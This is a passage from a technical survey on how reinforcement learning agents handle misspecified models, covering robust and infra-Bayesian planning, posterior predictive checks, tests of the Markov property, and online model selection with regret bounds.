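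An agent that learns a separate value for each action does badly here. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy perfectly. While the agent usually takes one box, the opaque box is usually full, so when the agent occasionally tries taking both, it tends to get \$11 instead of \$10. It therefore switches to taking both. The opaque box is then usually empty, so taking both usually pays \$1 and taking only the opaque box usually pays nothing. The agent keeps taking both and earns about \$1 per round instead of \$10.

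The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies instead. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, always taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and always taking both earns $1+10(1-\alpha)$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every level of accuracy.

The experimenters had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and only one model, which made the worst case the same as the average. The agent succeeded because it compared policies instead of actions, and a Bayesian agent that did the same would also succeed.

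The implementation handles only stateless problems, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next. It also needs a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. The light example shows how the update rule would matter in longer plans, but Aryal and colleagues do not test it on an MDP. They note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

### Robust objectives in deep reinforcement learning

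To handle larger problems, researchers have combined worst-case objectives with neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) builds the robust version of the value equation into MPO, a standard method for controlling simulated robots.

More recent methods guard against other kinds of error. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents against an adversary that changes the rewards. The adversary can make changes that have no effect on which policy is best, and removing these led to higher worst-case returns than standard worst-case training in a simple grid world. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses disturbances to the agent's observations. Its method estimates worst-case performance from experience already collected, and had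 the highest worst-case returns in the paper's tests.

An agent that can handle false observations may still fail if its wheels slip. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing robust methods, therefore records which kind of change each method is said to handle and tests that claim separately from the underlying learning algorithm.

A good worst-case score is evidence that a method protects against the kinds of disturbances the experimenters included. That is useful for a robot that may have to carry different loads, but it is little evidence of protection against errors nobody anticipated. Comparisons among robust methods also don't show that robustness works better than averaging. On some benchmarks, Ni and colleagues' agent, which simply averaged over its models, performed nearly as well as cautious methods.

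### When the set leaves out the truth

The main objection to worst-case planning is that the true model may be missing from the set, just as it may be missing from a prior. In the opening example, suppose a fourth model is true and B has a return of −50 under it. An agent that plans for the worst of the three listed models picks B and gets −50. Grand-Clément shows that a robust policy achieves its guaranteed return at least as often as the set contains the true model, so there is no guarantee if the set never contains it.

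A worst-case guarantee can hold even if the set excludes the true model, as long as it includes a model at least as bad for the policy. Petrik and Russell show that it is enough for the set to include, for every state and the action the policy takes there, transition probabilities that give an average next value no higher than the true one. In the chain task, the set of slip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3 excluded the true model, but the agent still earned 0.49, above the guaranteed 0.30. This was luck, because the same policy would earn only 0.14 if actions slipped with probability 0.9 in the fourth state and 0.2 elsewhere.

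A second reply is that a set can include environments that nobody could describe in detail. For example, the set of environments where an arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 at every step includes any mechanism that respects those limits, even an opponent more complex than the agent. A Bayesian agent would need a prior over those mechanisms. This is the strongest argument for infra-Bayesianism, because a designer may know a few reliable limits without knowing how the environment works, although those limits can still be wrong.

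The set can also grow when the models fit badly. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that their set contains the truth with high probability if its radius is at least the best model's distance from the truth, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. But the designer has to estimate that distance. Lanzani's penalty has a similar problem, because the agent measures its models against a broader set that must include the truth. KL penalties also prevent the adversary from producing any event that has zero probability under the benchmark, however small the penalty.

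A larger set of models is less likely to leave out the true one, but the agent gives up more reward by being cautious. For almost any untried action, someone can imagine a model in which it is disastrous. An agent that plans for the worst of these models, however unlikely, will almost never try anything new.

Whether caution is worth the lost reward depends on what it prevents. In the experiment with the trapped arm, choosing the worse arm for all 100 rounds lost 40 in a safe world, while always choosing the better one lost 960 in a risky world. A designer with no good estimate of the risk could reasonably accept a loss of 40 to avoid a possible loss of 960. In the chain task, widening the set reduced the agent's reward by two thirds, and there was no disaster to avoid.

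## How can an agent notice that none of its models is right?

Averaging over models and planning for the worst one both go wrong if none of the candidates is close to the truth. The agent cannot detect this from the posterior, because the probabilities add up to one even when every model fits badly. It has to compare its models with the data, not only with each other.

Statisticians call this model checking. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that model checking falls outside the formal theory of Bayesian updating. They think that treating updating as the whole of inference has encouraged researchers to fit and compare models without checking them.

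### Simulating the data again

The most common method is the posterior predictive check, which *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) traces to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. The analyst draws a model from the posterior, simulates a dataset as large as the real one, computes a summary of that dataset, and repeats this many times. If the real data's summary lies far outside the simulated range, something is wrong.

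Suppose a learner in the altered chain has 1,000 steps of data, spread evenly over the five states, and assumes the slip probability is the same in every state. Its data contain about 200 slips. Datasets simulated from its posterior mostly contain between 164 and 236, so the model passes a check on the total number of slips. But it fails badly if the summary is the number of slips in the fourth state, because the simulated datasets mostly contain 28 to 52 of those and the real one contains about 120.

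The total was a poor summary because the learner had already fitted its slip probability to it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) calls this the double use of the data, and proposes comparing the simulations with new data instead. New data would not help here because it would also contain slips on a fifth of steps. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) points out the more basic difficulty that someone has to design a summary for each kind of error they are worried about.

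Held-out prediction error also involves this choice, because it needs a standard of comparison. If the learner's model were right, its average log-likelihood would be −0.50 per step, and it scores exactly that on new data from the altered chain. The error shows up only when the model is compared with a more flexible one that has a separate slip probability for each state, which scores −0.39. The flexible model is needed only to show that better predictions were possible, so the agent doesn't have to be able to plan with it.

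*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a check can fail because the model is wrong or because the posterior was badly computed, and that passing a check is not enough to validate a model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that a failed check gives little guidance on how to build a better model.

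### Testing whether the past matters

An agent can check specifically for hidden state by testing whether earlier events improve a prediction based on the current observation and action, which they should not do in an MDP. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a statistical test that does not assume any particular form for the dynamics.

The test trains two predictors. The forward one predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the backward one uses the same information to guess the *previous* observation and action. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two predictors are unrelated:

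$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(g(x_{t+1})-\mathbb E[g(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t]\big)\big(h(x_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\mathbb E[h(x_{t-1},a_{t-1})\mid x_t,a_t]\big)\Big]=0$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are functions that turn observations and actions into numbers. The average stays at zero even if only one of the two predictors is accurate, which matters because both are machine learning models with errors. The test uses 100 random pairs of functions and several time gaps, takes the largest average, and compares it with what chance would produce.

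The device with the hidden charge shows why this works. Suppose the agent acts at random and, for simplicity, the observation excludes earlier payoffs. The forward predictor gives each push a probability of 1/2 of paying, so its error is +1/2 or −1/2. The backward predictor gives a probability of 1/2 that the previous action was a wait, so its error is also +1/2 or −1/2. Pushes pay exactly when they follow a wait, so the two errors always have the same sign, and their product averages 1/4 instead of 0.

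Shi and colleagues choose a length of memory by applying the test repeatedly. They first treat the latest set of measurements as the state, then the latest two sets, and so on until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test keeps rejecting it, they conclude that the problem is a POMDP.

They tried this on eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour's observation covered blood glucose, food and exercise. The action was the insulin dose, and the reward was higher the closer glucose stayed to the normal range. With memories of one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so the procedure stopped at four hours. Policies learned from half of the patients had an estimated return on the other half of −90.8 with one hour of memory, −52.6 with four, and between −65.1 and −54.9 with five to ten.

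Using more than one hour of data clearly helped. The choice of four hours is less certain, since two hours (−57.5) did better than three (−63.8), and nobody tried the policies on patients. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often. On the same data, a newer test gave p-values of 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for one, two, three and four hours. These results also support four hours at the usual 5% level, but would support two or three at the 1% level used in the original analysis.

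In the tiger problem, no fixed length of memory is enough to make the process Markov. Shi and colleagues simulated agents that listened 20 times, each time hearing the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7, before opening a door at random. At the 10% level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true position to the observation, the test rejected it about as often as expected by chance.

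*Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) directly estimates how many past steps the process depends on, and *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) tests whether an MDP's transitions and rewards are linear in a known set of features. The second test checks the form of the dynamics. A test of the Markov property would miss errors in that form when the process is still Markov, as the altered chain is.

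### What a narrow policy conceals

These checks can examine only the data the agent has. In the log of the human operator who could see when the device was charged, every push earns a reward and every wait earns none. The forward predictor makes no errors, so the test finds no sign of the hidden charge. The test's theory also assumes that actions depend only on the recorded observation, which isn't true of an operator watching a light. An agent that always pushes produces an equally uninformative log.

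The pricing firm that settled on a price of 5 has the same problem. Its self-confirming belief has the wrong slope for demand but passes any check against the firm's own sales.

More varied actions do not guarantee detection either. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) measures how much earlier observations improve predictions. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's error, one with access to earlier steps and one without. The score is the share of the remaining error that the earlier steps remove.

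One experiment hid the velocities in a simulated task where a cart balances a pole. On data from a trained policy, the score was 0.421, and a policy with a short memory earned the maximum reward of 500, compared with 43 for one without memory. On data from a random policy, the score was only 0.002. Mysore suggests that the missing velocities matter more in the narrow range of situations that a trained policy visits. But velocity affects the next position under any policy, so the low score is a missed detection.

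Mysore also added noise that carried over from one step to the next, in 16 combinations of task and learning method. As the noise became more persistent, the score rose in seven combinations and fell in eight. The forest had often learned to predict the noise, which left nothing for the second stage to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the observations are Markov.

### Judging learners by their results

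An agent can also check whether acting on a model earns as much reward as it should, regardless of the model's predictions. *Effects of Model Misspecification on Bayesian Bandits* (2020), a study of agents that optimise user interfaces, recommends using predictive checks to improve a model and then comparing agents on the measure the designer wants to raise. This comparison is slow and expensive, but necessary to find out whether the improvement is useful in practice.

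Joseph and colleagues estimated each model's reward from recorded data. Online model selection instead runs several complete learners in the real environment and gives more trials to those that do well. In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) use a bound for each learner, $R_i(n)$, which is the most regret it should have after $n$ rounds if its assumptions hold. They call a learner misspecified if its regret exceeds this bound, so a learner with a false model that still leads to good actions counts as well specified.

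In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks the learner whose promised regret so far is smallest, so that all the promises stay roughly equal.
2. It lets that learner act and update, and adds the reward to the learner's total, $U_i$.
3. It drops learner $i$ if, for some other learner $j$,

$$\frac{U_i}{n_i}+\frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i}+w_i<\frac{U_j}{n_j}-w_j$$

The margins $w_i$ and $w_j$ allow for chance and shrink as the learners play more rounds. If learner $i$'s guarantee holds, the left-hand side is at least the best average reward any learner could earn. The right-hand side is a cautious estimate of what learner $j$ has earned. If the left-hand side is below the right-hand side, learner $i$'s guarantee must have failed.

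Suppose learner A has a claimed regret bound of $2\sqrt n$ after $n$ plays but is stuck on an action that pays 0.5 on average, while the best action pays 0.7. Learner B has a claimed bound of $4\sqrt n$, and its actual regret is $\sqrt n$. The algorithm keeps the two bounds equal, so it plays A four times as often as B. With margins of $2/\sqrt n$ on each learner's average reward, it drops A after about 2,500 plays, by which time A has lost 500 units of reward. B alone would have lost about 56 over the same total number of rounds. A's regret reached its claimed bound after 100 plays, so the algorithm needed about 25 times as many plays to detect the violation.

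A smaller gap takes longer to detect. If A's action yielded a reward of 0.68 instead, the algorithm would need about 250,000 plays of A to drop it, and would lose 5,000 in reward over those plays.

Now suppose there are $M$ learners, $B$ of which break their promises, and that the best of the others promises a regret of $d\sqrt n$. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret after $T$ rounds is at most

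$$\big(M+d\sqrt B\big)\,d\sqrt T$$

The average loss per round therefore falls to zero, even though several bad learners take part. If each bad learner loses at least a fixed amount per round, the term $d\sqrt B$ eventually stops mattering.

Comparing models by their earnings selects well in cases where a posterior does not. For example, the pricing firm with a true intercept of 17 became certain of the model that led to the worse price. If each model ran as a separate learner, the algorithm would compare earnings of 30 and 36 per period and move towards the better price.

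The guarantee holds only if at least one learner performs as well as promised. If A and B were both stuck on actions with a reward of 0.5, neither would ever trigger the test, because the algorithm estimates what reward is possible only from what its learners have achieved. The learner with the highest average reward is always kept, however low that average is. Like a posterior, the test can only compare the candidates it has, although it compares them by reward.

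### When the size of the error is unknown

Many learners tolerate misspecification if they are given an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the model's error, but designers usually don't know $\varepsilon$. Setting it too high makes the learner explore too much, and setting it too low invalidates the learner's guarantee.

Pacchiano and colleagues therefore run several copies of one learner, each assuming half as much model error as the one before. With ten features and a million rounds, eight copies are enough to cover errors from about 0.32 down to 0.0025. The first copy's loss bound is the largest possible loss, so it always holds. Including this copy ensures that the algorithm's guarantee applies even though no model is right.

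*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) solved the same problem for contextual bandits, where each decision depends on the current situation but does not affect the next one. With a finite set of actions, the basic learner gives an action a probability of about $1/(K+\gamma g)$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $g$ is how much worse the action looks than the best one. With ten actions, an action that looks 0.1 worse gets 5% of the trials when $\gamma=100$ and 0.9% when $\gamma=1{,}000$. Larger model errors require a smaller $\gamma$, so that the learner relies less on its predictions. A second algorithm chooses among copies of the learner tuned to different sizes of error.

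For linear models with $d$ features, this brings the regret down to the order of

$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$$

ignoring logarithms, without knowledge of $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is an average over the situations the learner actually meets, which can be much smaller than the worst error anywhere. No algorithm can do much better in general. With ten features, an error of 0.01 and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000 and the second about 32,000. Adapting to misspecification spares the designer from guessing $\varepsilon$, but the learner still pays for the error in every round.

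Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) take a simpler approach in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. Their agent returns to a safe policy when the evidence suggests that misspecification is increasing its regret, and it needs no second algorithm.

### Recent methods and their costs

For deep reinforcement learning, nobody can give a reliable bound on a learner's regret in advance. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) removes the need for one. Its method starts every learner with the same low regret estimate and doubles a learner's estimate each time it fails the test. That learner then gets a smaller share of the trials but is not dropped, so it can recover from a slow start.

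*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) applied the method to three neural networks of different designs learning four Atari games. The method scored about as well as the best network trained alone. That network received 58% of the training in Pong but 41 to 46% in the other games, so more than half of the training in those games went to the two worse networks. Training all three equally would have given those two networks two thirds.

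An ordinary bandit algorithm did worse in a similar test with simulated robots, because it committed to the learner that was best at the start and missed others that overtook it later. Selection can also protect against unlucky training runs. If each run has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that four independent runs all fail is below 1%.

An agent can also use a posterior to choose among learners. In *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026), the selector samples an average reward for each action from its posterior, calculates how much each learner's past actions would have lost if those rewards were true, and runs the learner with the smallest loss. One test included actions that gave no reward but revealed which other action was best. When one of the available learners could use those actions, the selector did better than posterior sampling alone.

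The selector's guarantee assumes a correct prior. In tests with two actions, a selector that initially favoured the wrong action recovered if one of its four learners had the right prior, but did poorly if none did. Its model class always contained the true model, so these tests do not show what would happen if every model were wrong.

In all these methods, the agent finds out that a learner is bad by letting it act. This is acceptable in a video game, where a bad episode only wastes time. But suppose one learner's model leaves out the chance that a machine will break down for good. The selector would switch to another learner only after breakdowns had occurred, and if there is only one machine, no other learner could be tried after the first breakdown.
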